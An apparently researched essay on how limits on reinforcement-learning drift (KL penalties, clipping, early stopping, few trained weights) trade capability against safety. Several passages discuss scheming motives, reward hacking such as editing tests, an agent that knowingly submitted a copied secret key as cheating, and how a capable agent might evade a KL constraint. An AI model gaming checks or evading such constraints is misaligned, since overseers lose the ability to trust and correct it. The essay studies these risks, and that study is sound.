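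Wang and colleagues count the result as a new capability. They treat a problem as out of reach if the success rate is below 2.3%, roughly the upper bound on the rate after 128 failed tries, and as solvable if it is 12.5% or more. In their own example, raising the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70% raises the overall rate from 0.24% to 17%, so the problem goes from out of reach to solvable. Yet the base model, at 0.24%, would solve the problem at least once in 1,024 tries about 92% of the time. A researcher who used 1,024 tries would probably call the same improvement elicitation.

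More sampling would not settle whether the ability to solve the 20-step problem is new. It is old in the sense that the base model can do every step, but new in the sense that the base model would not produce a full solution in any practical number of tries. Neither description measures how far the model has moved. At about 2 nats per step, the same improvement over 200 steps would take about 400 nats. Evidence that RL only strengthens known steps is therefore not evidence that it moves a model only a little.

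## What a tight limit on training costs in capability

The safety case for limiting reinforcement learning treats pretraining as a prior over an AI's motivations and reinforcement learning as the evidence that updates it. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the motivations that earn the most reward are seeking reward or influence for its own sake, scheming, and patchworks of narrow drives that fit the training tasks. The post argues that many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never happened to try them.

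The post does not propose a limit or give a safe number of nats. Quantilization, an older idea, is more specific. A quantilizer scores the outputs of a trusted policy and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction q, so no output can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted policy. Some people interested in AI safety see reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a smoother version of this, with the base model as the trusted policy.

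A KL limit gives a much weaker guarantee than a quantilizer, because KL divergence is an average. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 in 148 outputs stays within 5 nats of the trusted policy. If the trusted policy does something harmful once in a million times, the quantilizer does it at most 0.015% of the time. A policy constrained only by a KL limit of 5 nats could do it 41% of the time.

### Defining the cost

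For a limit of D nats, let J(D) be the highest average reward of any policy with KL(policy ‖ base) ≤ D. The reward lost to the limit is the highest average reward possible without it, minus J(D). Experiments can only measure the reward a particular training method achieved under the limit, which may be well below J(D).

A KL penalty sets a price per nat instead of a limit. At the optimum, β equals the slope of J, so the policy moves away from the base for as long as one more nat buys at least β in reward. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.05, each extra nat has to add five percentage points of accuracy. If a run ends with a better penalized score than it started with, then

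KL(policy ‖ base) < (gain in accuracy) / β.

A gain of 40 points at β = 0.05 therefore implies a divergence of less than 8 nats per response.

Developers who want a limit in nats can adjust β during training. According to Lambert, the target-KL controller from early work on human feedback changed β by up to 2% per update. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same distance. But a tenfold increase in β takes at least 116 updates, so a model that drifts quickly can overshoot the limit.

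*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose β without trial and error. The method finds the value that gives the most reward per unit of statistical distinguishability, which is how easily a test could tell the trained model from the reference. That value may be a sensible balance between reward and drift, but the method does not establish what distance from the reference would be safe.

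### Accuracy at different penalties

Shah and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with β set to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. With the two estimator arrangements that trained stably, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on held-out problems when the penalty was lower. The table gives results for the arrangement with the correct gradient. The last column is calculated from the inequality above, assuming accuracy on the training problems rose as much as it did on MATH-500.

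| Model | β | MATH-500 | College physics | College biology | Implied ceiling on KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 26.3% | 13.3% | 17.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 61.4% | 41.9% | 51.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.05 | 64.0% | 50.8% | 64.7% | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before training | 32.6% | 43.2% | 59.2% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 46.2% | 61.7% | 76.8% | 1.4 |
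| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.05 | 48.1% | 67.1% | 79.6% | 3.1 |

Doubling the penalty from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered mathematics scores by two or three points, so a fairly tight limit left most of the gain on these problems intact. It lowered scores more in the sciences, which were not part of the training. This is surprising because one purpose of a penalty is to protect other abilities. Formatting may partly explain it. The untrained Qwen model scored 13.3% in physics with a chat template and 28.2% without one, so some of its gain from training probably came from learning to answer in the template's format, and a stronger penalty may have slowed that learning.

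A penalty can also remove drift that doesn't increase reward. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained on the same problems reached a given training reward at a lower whole-response KL when the penalty was stronger.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that common implementations of the penalty would enforce a limit once a model has drifted far from its base. Many of them penalize each token separately and ignore how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. This made little difference near the base, but the estimator that GRPO uses made little progress when the task was to pull an 8-billion-weight model towards a distant 70-billion-weight one. β alone also does not determine the distance. Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs all used a β of 0.05 but ended at very different distances from their base models.

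### Why several recipes dropped the penalty

According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 dropped the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Omitting it also saves the compute needed to run a reference model. Lambert adds that automatic checkers are much harder to over-optimize than the learned reward models for which developers first adopted the penalty.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 tool calls per attempt. According to Lambert, a coauthor, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omitted the penalty (β = 0). The 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.4% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite and from 20.5% to 29.6% on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its score on AIME, given the same tools, rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, so training without a penalty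 did not make it worse at mathematics.

Runs often collapsed after 300 steps, and Ivison and colleagues found other remedies, including sampling 32 attempts per task instead of 8, computing the model's final layer in FP32 and making the test environments more reliable. The main source of instability in these long tasks was divergence between the copy of the model that generates text and the copy being trained. Their algorithm, DPPO, ignores a token when the two copies' probabilities for it differ by more than 0.1. This keeps the two copies close while both move away from the base.

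A small penalty sometimes raises accuracy instead. Shah and colleagues found that training on stale samples was unstable without a penalty and stable at β = 0.005. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries. Without a penalty, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy later leveled off. Starting at β = 0.005 and lowering it to zero by step 80 kept the model exploring for longer, and accuracy continued to improve. Penalties this small would hardly serve as a safety limit, however. At β = 0.005, each nat of divergence has to raise the success rate by only half a percentage point, so the inequality allows up to 200 nats for a model that goes from always failing to always succeeding.

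### Tighter clipping and earlier stopping

There is less evidence on clipping, but two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B allow a rough comparison. SimpleRL, the more tightly constrained recipe, changed far fewer next-token distributions than DAPO and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 17 points, compared with DAPO's 37. If the constraints caused the whole difference, they reduced the gain by more than half, but the two recipes also differed in other ways.

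Stopping early can sacrifice much less capability. In Yue and colleagues' run on olympiad-level problems, for example, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first third of training. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) trained a small mathematics model with GRPO on grade-school problems and found that its scores on harder tests peaked after 100 to 200 steps. Accuracy rose from 56% to about 67% on MATH and from 13.3% to about 20% on AIME, a difference of only two problems out of 30, before both scores lost part of the gain. On a larger and harder training set, AIME scores fluctuated between checkpoints, so no early stopping point was clearly best.

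These results suggest that stopping early loses little capability when the training problems are few or easy. But limiting the number of steps only loosely limits how far the model moves from its base, because a higher learning rate can move it just as far in fewer steps.

### Training very few weights

Another way to limit training is to adjust fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, giving W + AB. At rank 1, A is a single column and B is a single row. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) that even rank 1 can match training all the weights. Rank 1 still requires training about 3 million numbers for an 8-billion-weight model.

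Morris and colleagues went much lower with a method called TinyLoRA, which changes each matrix to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the original matrix, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the coefficients v, which many matrices can share. The table shows results with GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Numbers trained | Average accuracy | Share of the full gain |
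|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 40.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 37.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 196 | 43.7% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 392 | 52.8% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100,352 | 55.0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All 7.6 billion | 59.5% | 100% |

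Under the limit, the instruction-tuned model scored slightly lower than with full training. The gap was larger for the mathematics model, which had more to gain. On AIME 2024, the mathematics model scored 30% with 100,352 trained numbers and 40% with full training, a difference of three problems. The full-training scores come from another group's paper, so differences in setup may account for part of the gap.

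In the best-known result, Morris and colleagues report that training 13 numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on the grade-school math set GSM8K. Their table of benchmark results shows a much smaller gain, from 88.2% for the same untrained model to 91.8% for the 13-number version. The two starting scores probably reflect different prompts or answer formats, in which case much of the 15-point gain may have come from adapting to the format.

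SFT did much worse than GRPO, reaching 83% against 91% with 13 trained numbers, and 84% against 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant details that SFT has to store. They also suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and mainly learns a style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, and very small updates worked better in larger models. All the tests were in mathematics.

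### Why few weights can still mean a large change

Training thirteen numbers can change far more than thirteen weights. When matrices share coefficients, adjusting one coefficient alters every matrix that uses it and can change almost every weight in each. The number of coefficients also doesn't limit how large they can grow. For small weight changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so making a coefficient ten times as large multiplies the divergence by about a hundred.

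Developers also tend to compensate for training fewer parameters by changing each one more. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) sets the learning rate so that every version of TinyLoRA changes the weight matrices by the same amount per step. A version with one trainable parameter then needs a learning rate 100 times as high as a version with 10,000. Morris and colleagues instead tried a range of learning rates for each parameter count and kept the best.

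Thirteen bf16 numbers hold 208 bits, so training only those numbers can produce at most about 4 × 10⁶² different models. 208 bits is too little space to store many facts or shape behavior in fine detail. But if adjusting a model along a few random directions is enough to bring out much better mathematics, it might also be enough to bring out an unwanted tendency that the base model already has.

### Where a limit is cheap and where it is costly

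Inverting the formula for the smallest possible divergence gives the highest success rate a model can reach on a single prompt under a given divergence limit.

| Base model's success rate | Limit of 1 nat | Limit of 3 nats | Limit of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 53% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 26% | 76% |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 2.4% | 7.1% | 23% |

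In principle, then, a limit of a few nats does not reduce performance on problems the base model often solves, but reduces it considerably on those it almost never solves. Real training needs a looser limit than the table suggests, because it also changes wording, length and method. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) likewise argues that a KL penalty matters little when the model needs only a small change and hinders learning when the model needs a large one, although removing the penalty is often unwise.

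In the terminal experiments, about 40% of the sampled tasks produced no success in 32 attempts, so the model learned only from tasks it could already solve sometimes. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, and the nearest policy that always solves it is 3.9 nats away. So at any one moment, a fairly small limit measured from the current model could still leave room to learn such tasks. A limit measured from the original base sacrifices more capability as training continues, because problems that were once out of reach become learnable.

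A limit per response creates a different problem on long tasks. The earlier 20-step example needed about 40 nats. If a task has 200 such steps and the same 40-nat limit, an even split leaves 0.2 nats per step. That raises the success rate per step from 10% to only 33%, so the model would almost never finish. A limit per token avoids this because the total grows with the length of the response, but the total can then be too large to restrain much. The terminal agents could use up to 65,536 tokens per attempt, which at 0.01 nats per token allows about 655 nats. For long tasks, there may therefore be no limit that constrains the plan as a whole and still leaves the agent useful.

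### How resetting the reference defeats a limit

Many models go through several stages of training, and developers may measure each stage's KL from the model at the start of that stage. The final model's KL from the original base can then exceed the sum of the limits. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million tries and each stage has a limit of 3 nats. The first stage can raise the success rate to 26%. The second can raise it from there to 100% with a KL of only 1.4 nats, well within its limit. The final model is then 13.8 nats from the original base, more than three times the two stages' combined 4.4 nats.

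This can happen because each divergence is an average over a different model's responses. The first stage greatly raises the probability of correct responses, but only 26% of responses are correct after that stage, so the increase has a weight of only 26% in the average. After the second stage, every response is correct, so the increase has full weight.

Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. This makes resets attractive to developers who want capability, but it also lets the model move further from its pretrained behavior. Developers who want the model to stay near that behavior would need to keep the original base as the reference through every stage.

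### Whether a limit would reduce scheming

These experiments measured capability, so the safety benefit of a limit is still a matter of argument. The argument for it is that training can select for scheming only if scheming earns more reward, and scheming can earn more only by changing what the model does. A tight limit leaves less room for such changes, and the model keeps more of whatever decency it picked up from human text.

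Critics reply that a KL penalty constrains wording more than plans, because the divergence adds up over every token and a decision to cheat may depend on very few of them. Suppose a base model edits the tests instead of fixing the code in 1 of 20 attempts. A policy that always edits the tests can diverge from the base model by as little as 3 nats and still explain what it is doing in natural prose. Shah and colleagues' run at β = 0.05 could have moved the Qwen model by more than 3 nats.

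Motives are even harder to limit this way. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that different motives can produce identical behavior in training and radically different outcomes in deployment. If a model began to behave well for strategic reasons without changing any of its training outputs, its KL on the training prompts would be zero. The limit would weaken the pressure towards such a motive but would not detect it if it arose anyway.

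A behavior's rarity in the base model may not keep it from spreading during training either. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which some responses involve reasoning about how to get reward and others simply do the task. The first kind can take over even if it starts out very rare, as long as training covers enough different environments and the reasoning gives an advantage on average and carries over well between them. The simulations run until training has nothing more to change, so they don't show what a limit would prevent, and the post warns against taking the details seriously.

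Cohen and colleagues also argue that a KL constraint may fail to restrain advanced agents. The constraint is supposed to prevent the very bad behavior that even a rarely wrong reward can cause. But a base model that predicts what a trusted person would do is uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it has to assign some probability to strange actions. A capable agent could steer into such situations and then act strangely while keeping its KL divergence from the base model small.

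For some kinds of cheating, developers can improve the reward instead of limiting the training. After training without a penalty, one of Ivison and colleagues' agents copied a secret key that it was supposed to work out, called this cheating in its reasoning and submitted the result anyway. A language model that reviewed the original training tasks judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution. Training on repaired tasks also raised capability, giving a score of 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite compared with 59.8% for the original tasks. Better checks would not remove the concern about scheming, because even a perfect check gives the same reward to a schemer and an honest model if both solve the task.

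## Whether the distance stays short in longer and larger runs

Most of the studies that found small changes used small models and short runs. As recently as October, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained models with 12 and 14 billion weights for only 200 steps (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026). The companies that build the strongest models train them for much longer and publish little about how far the training moves them.

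### How much reinforcement learning large models get

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is one of the few large models with a published figure for reinforcement learning compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its reinforcement learning took 100,000 hours on H800 chips, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If that percentage compares chip-hours, the share of arithmetic operations was probably smaller. The research group Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, R1-Zero's share would be about 2%.

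Reinforcement learning probably takes a larger share of training compute in newer models. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base. Outside guesses of the share for frontier models range from about 20% to more than half.

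By a rough estimate, a Claude model released in 2026 may have used 300 to 1,100 times as many operations for reinforcement learning as R1-Zero. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used at most 10²⁶ operations, including those for reinforcement learning. If a model used that many and a fifth went to reinforcement learning, that share would be 2 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² for R1-Zero's run on Epoch AI's assumptions. The one-fifth share is a guess, so the estimate is equally uncertain.

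The table compares some of the runs with published sizes. Hours on different chips are not equivalent.

| Run | Model | RL steps | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 and 14 billion weights | 200 | Not given |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion weights | About 2,000 | 16,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion weights | More than 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, smaller model | 8 billion weights | 7,400 | 100,000 |
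| Khatri and colleagues, larger model | Llama-4 Scout, 16 experts | 7,100 | 50,000 |

### What ProRL found

The best-known evidence that longer training adds new abilities comes from ProRL, a 2025 project in which Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, a much wider mix than most studies use.

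To keep such a long run stable, Liu and colleagues used a KL penalty and took steps to keep the model's choices varied. They also reset the reference model from time to time, so the penalty did not limit the total distance from the original base. This fits the weight comparison, in which the ProRL models had the smallest shares of unchanged weights.

On some tasks, the base model never produced a correct solution, while the trained model succeeded nearly every time. Liu and colleagues conclude that no amount of sampling would have produced these solutions from the base model. But their curves stop at 256 tries, so the base model's success rate could be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, the nearest policy that always succeeds is only about 4.5 nats from the base model.

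The evidence is stronger if the base model fails on every problem in a task. If it fails 256 times on each of 100 problems, its average success rate is probably below 1 in 8,500. A trained model that always succeeds would then have to be at least 9 nats from the base per problem, on average. Even so, the base model might already be able to do every step, as in the earlier 20-step example. Formatting could also explain some of the zero scores, as Wu and colleagues found on two puzzle tasks.

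Later tests suggest that ProRL-style training adds some solutions and removes others. Wu and colleagues found that the second version of ProRL lost solutions to far more problems than it gained solutions to. Their counts combine many kinds of problem, so gains on unfamiliar puzzles may be real even if losses elsewhere outnumber them.

Cheng and colleagues saw similar gains in coverage after only 200 steps of training on mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection of generated reasoning tasks, their 14-billion-weight Qwen model solved 34% of the problems within 1,024 tries before training and 51% after. On most mathematics benchmarks, the model's coverage fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. Coverage can therefore widen in a short run, and it might not widen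 in a long run on a narrow set of problems.

They also compared the strategies the model used before and after training. A language model sorted the solutions to 240 questions by their main strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification. With equal numbers of responses from each model, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. The base model may also use these strategies, because one that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 responses.

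### Whether more steps keep adding abilities

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results by arguing that training has two stages. At first, training mainly reinforces solutions the model already favors, which can narrow what it can solve. With prolonged training, the model explores more, and rarer solutions gain probability.

This would explain why Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall over 450 steps while ProRL reported new solutions after 2,000. But the two runs also differed in their tasks, base models and use of reference resets, so the number of steps may not explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues, who pretrained models on arithmetic word problems, attribute the conflict to the choice of tasks. They conclude that reinforcement learning widens coverage only on tasks that pretraining covered thinly and the model can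 barely do.

More training steps alone eventually stopped helping ProRL. *BroRL* (2025) describes continued training from the second version's 3,000-step checkpoint, where performance had plateaued. After nearly 134 more hours, the model's mathematics score had slipped from a peak of 62.08 to 62.02, and its Reasoning Gym score had fallen from a peak of 62.10 to 61.45. Only its coding score was still rising slightly. Drawing many more samples per problem worked better than taking more steps.

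One likely reason is that larger groups of responses more often include rare successes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses includes a success only 15% of the time, while a group of 500 almost always does. A run may therefore plateau because its groups rarely include a success on the remaining problems, even though the model could learn more from larger groups.

Some evidence also suggests that most of the internal change happens early. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to recognizable properties of the text. About 86% of the total strengthening of features occurred in the first 50 steps. The early changes mostly concerned formatting, while changes associated with reasoning built up more slowly and brought a modest further gain.

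The same paper examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model got right only after training. The base model solved each of them within 64 tries. These problems were too easy to be a good test of new abilities, and early changes in formatting are weak evidence of what thousands of training steps on hard problems would do.

### Accuracy over 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest controlled study of how reinforcement learning scales, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained mainly on mathematics, without a KL penalty, and measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as those in training. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve:

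R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting accuracy, C is the compute used so far, and A is the level at which accuracy flattens out. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. With B at 1.7, the value for the longest run, a model has made 98% of its eventual gain after using ten times C_mid.

The curve predicted that run well. Its fit to data from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the earliest part, gave an accuracy ceiling of 64.5%, and accuracy was leveling off near 65% at 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 100%.

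The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. The larger model, Llama-4 Scout, passed the smaller one's final accuracy with a sixth of the RL compute. Allowing longer responses raised the ceiling, and in one comparison, computing the model's final layer in FP32 raised it from 52% to 61%. Removing problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also helped, which agrees with the earlier evidence that further training on solved problems does more harm than good.

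A predictable accuracy curve doesn't mean that the distance from the base is predictable or levels off, because a model can keep changing its wording or methods after its accuracy stops rising. Khatri and colleagues even found that with small batches, accuracy on held-out training-style problems kept improving while scores on separate benchmarks stagnated.

Cheng and colleagues tested similar curves on a wider range of tasks. How well the early part of a run predicted the later part depended on the training data and the kind of task. Forecasts for mathematics may therefore be much more reliable than forecasts for abilities that the training doesn't target.

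### Extrapolating the drift

Without a measurement of KL at frontier scale, one can only extrapolate from shorter runs. A run of 7,400 steps is 37 times as long as a run of 200. A model that was 10 nats from its base after 200 steps would be about 370 nats away after 7,400 if the directions of its steps are unrelated, or about 13,700 if they all point the same way.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that successive gradients in reinforcement learning are almost unrelated, which favors the low end. But even a weak shared direction matters over thousands of steps. If 5% of each step's length lies in a shared direction and the rest is random, the same extension multiplies the divergence by about 480, to 4,800 nats. A shared direction this weak would be easy to miss when comparing one gradient with the last few.

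These figures assume equal steps and outputs equally sensitive to changes in every direction. They also use an approximation that fails for large changes, so they mainly show how uncertain the extrapolation is. Drift could slow as the model runs out of problems with mixed results, the only ones that give GRPO a signal. It could also continue if developers keep adding harder problems. Each new set would need only a short move from the current model, but these moves could add up to a long distance from the base.

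Under Cheng and colleagues' theory, a long run could eliminate a strategy without producing a large reverse KL. They treat solving a problem as choosing a strategy and then executing it. In the limit of complete training with a vanishing KL penalty, the model keeps only the strategies that the most closely related training problems support, and the relative probabilities of those strategies stay the same as in the base model.

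Suppose the base model uses search 70% of the time and algebra 30% on a new problem, and related training problems support search more often. The fully trained model always uses search. If only algebra works on the new problem, the model's chance of success falls from 30% to zero, yet the reverse KL for the choice of strategy is only 0.36 nats. The theory assumes fixed internal features and complete convergence, so real models needn't lose algebra entirely. Still, a small reverse KL after a long run would not show that the model had kept its old abilities.

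### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures add

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published measurements of their base models' pretraining loss, the average negative log probability that a model gives to each token of unseen text. A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has produced.

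Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. In one of the post's examples, GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report on the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite a lower loss than o3.

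These comparisons show that later training can add a great deal of capability to a base of given quality, but not how far it moved the model. Two models with equal loss need not share a base, and the score combines the effects of all the training after pretraining. A large gain in capability is also compatible with a small divergence.

A limit on pretraining loss could encourage companies to move their models further from the base. Kaplan warns that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

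Distance from the base is also becoming harder to interpret, because the base itself may reflect earlier reinforcement learning. Companies train new models on solutions written by older ones, and a growing share of internet text comes from language models. If a base model has already learned to reason from such text, reinforcement learning may move it only slightly, though the final model could be much farther from one trained only on human writing.

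### Odd language in models' reasoning

Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer regardless of how the reasoning reads, and some models' reasoning has become strange. R1-Zero mixed languages within a solution, and its reasoning was often hard to read. DeepSeek trained its successor, R1, with an added reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that o3's reasoning used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in ways that didn't match their ordinary meanings.

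Some people interested in AI safety take the readability of models' reasoning as evidence that reinforcement learning has changed the models little. Imitating human text produces readable reasoning, but if the reward ignores readability, enough reinforcement learning should replace human language with whatever works best, which might look like random tokens. Today's reasoning looks far more like English than random tokens, so they conclude that most of what the models do still comes from imitation.

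The argument does rule out extreme drift. If a trained model gave a probability near 1 to tokens that its base gave a probability of 1 in 100,000, the divergence would be about 11.5 nats per token, or nearly 58,000 nats over 5,000 tokens. But text can remain readable even when its total divergence from the base is large. At 0.1 nats per token, each chosen token is on average only about 10% more likely than under the base, and a reader would probably notice nothing unusual, yet the divergence over 5,000 tokens is 500 nats.

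Critics of the argument also doubt that a model's words reveal much about the reasoning behind them. A language model carries information from one token to the next partly through the text it writes, and its training starts from human language. Both facts would tend to keep the text readable even if reinforcement learning had changed how the model chooses its next step. Readable text can also leave out important steps or use words in new senses.

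Human language may be an efficient way to reason about many subjects. If so, a model would gain little by abandoning it, and readability would be weak evidence of how much training has taken place. DeepSeek's language reward lowered performance, which suggests that unrestricted text gives at least a small advantage, though the reward may also have interfered with training in other ways.

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* draws the opposite conclusion and takes the odd language as a sign that strong reinforcement learning does more than select from what a model learned in pretraining. It starts from the idea that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, or personas, and that fine-tuning selects among them. If reinforcement learning only made a model act more like its most careful and capable persona, its reasoning should stay broadly human rather than become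 less readable. The essay also asks at what point reinforcement learning starts to do more than select.

A few strange words are not enough to locate that transition. Thirty words that each add 10 nats would move a response 300 nats from the base, even if they contributed nothing to the reasoning. To test whether the strange words help the model answer correctly, researchers could replace them with ordinary ones and see whether accuracy falls, much as in the token-swapping experiments.

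### Credit by compute and by information

People also disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning. Those who emphasize imitation point out that a reward carries little information. One rough estimate is that reinforcement learning might supply only 0.01% of the information the model learns, even if it took half of the training compute.

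Companies' spending is hard to explain if that figure also describes the value of the training. A company that wants the best model should shift compute towards whichever method improves the model more per extra dollar. If it devotes a fifth of its compute to reinforcement learning, it presumably expects the last portion to be about as useful as the last portion of pretraining. This is possible because much of what pretraining teaches has little bearing on the tasks customers pay for, and because pretraining has diminishing returns. In a typical power law, ten times the compute reduces the reducible loss by only about 11%.

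The 0.01% figure doesn't predict how much the weights change either, because training on a successful response adjusts the probability of every token in it. Spending is also a poor measure of distance, since a company could spend heavily on reliability while leaving the model's behavior mostly unchanged. Of these measures, only a direct comparison of outputs would show how far the model has moved.

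### What the 2026 mathematics results show

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

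These results show that language models can produce new mathematics, since a model cannot have memorized the solution to an open problem. But the base model might also have found such a solution once in a very large number of tries.

Suppose a proof requires 100 good decisions in a row and the base model makes each one correctly 60% of the time. Its chance of finishing is less than 1 in 10²², so in practice it never proves the theorem. If training raises the rate to 98% per decision, the model finishes 13% of the time. That change moves it about 42 nats from the base, or less than 0.001 nats per token over a 50,000-token solution. A model that had learned entirely new methods could also prove the theorem.

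Better base models may also explain much of the progress. OpenAI links its major results in mathematics to a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A stronger base model would succeed more often before reinforcement learning, so the later training would have less to add.

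Mathematicians can often follow AI proofs using concepts they already have, which suggests that the models still draw on human mathematics. But most human discoveries also rearrange familiar ideas around one new insight, so a proof that uses familiar ideas doesn't show that its new insight came from pretraining.

AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can in principle go much further. It learned Go without human games and surpassed centuries of human knowledge in about three days of training. But Go has exact rules and every game ends in a clear result, so a program can practice without limit. Research mathematics has proof checkers but no comparable supply of problems at every level of difficulty, and the language models, unlike AlphaZero, started from human texts.

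OpenAI could measure the distance for these results even if its base model never solved the problems. It could run the base model once over each of the trained model's responses, including the failures, and record the probability of every token under both models. The average log-ratio across responses would estimate the reverse KL, and large gaps at single tokens would show which choices the base model would rarely have made. To test whether the base model could do each step, researchers could give it the proof up to one of those tokens, sample many continuations, and grade them with a proof checker.
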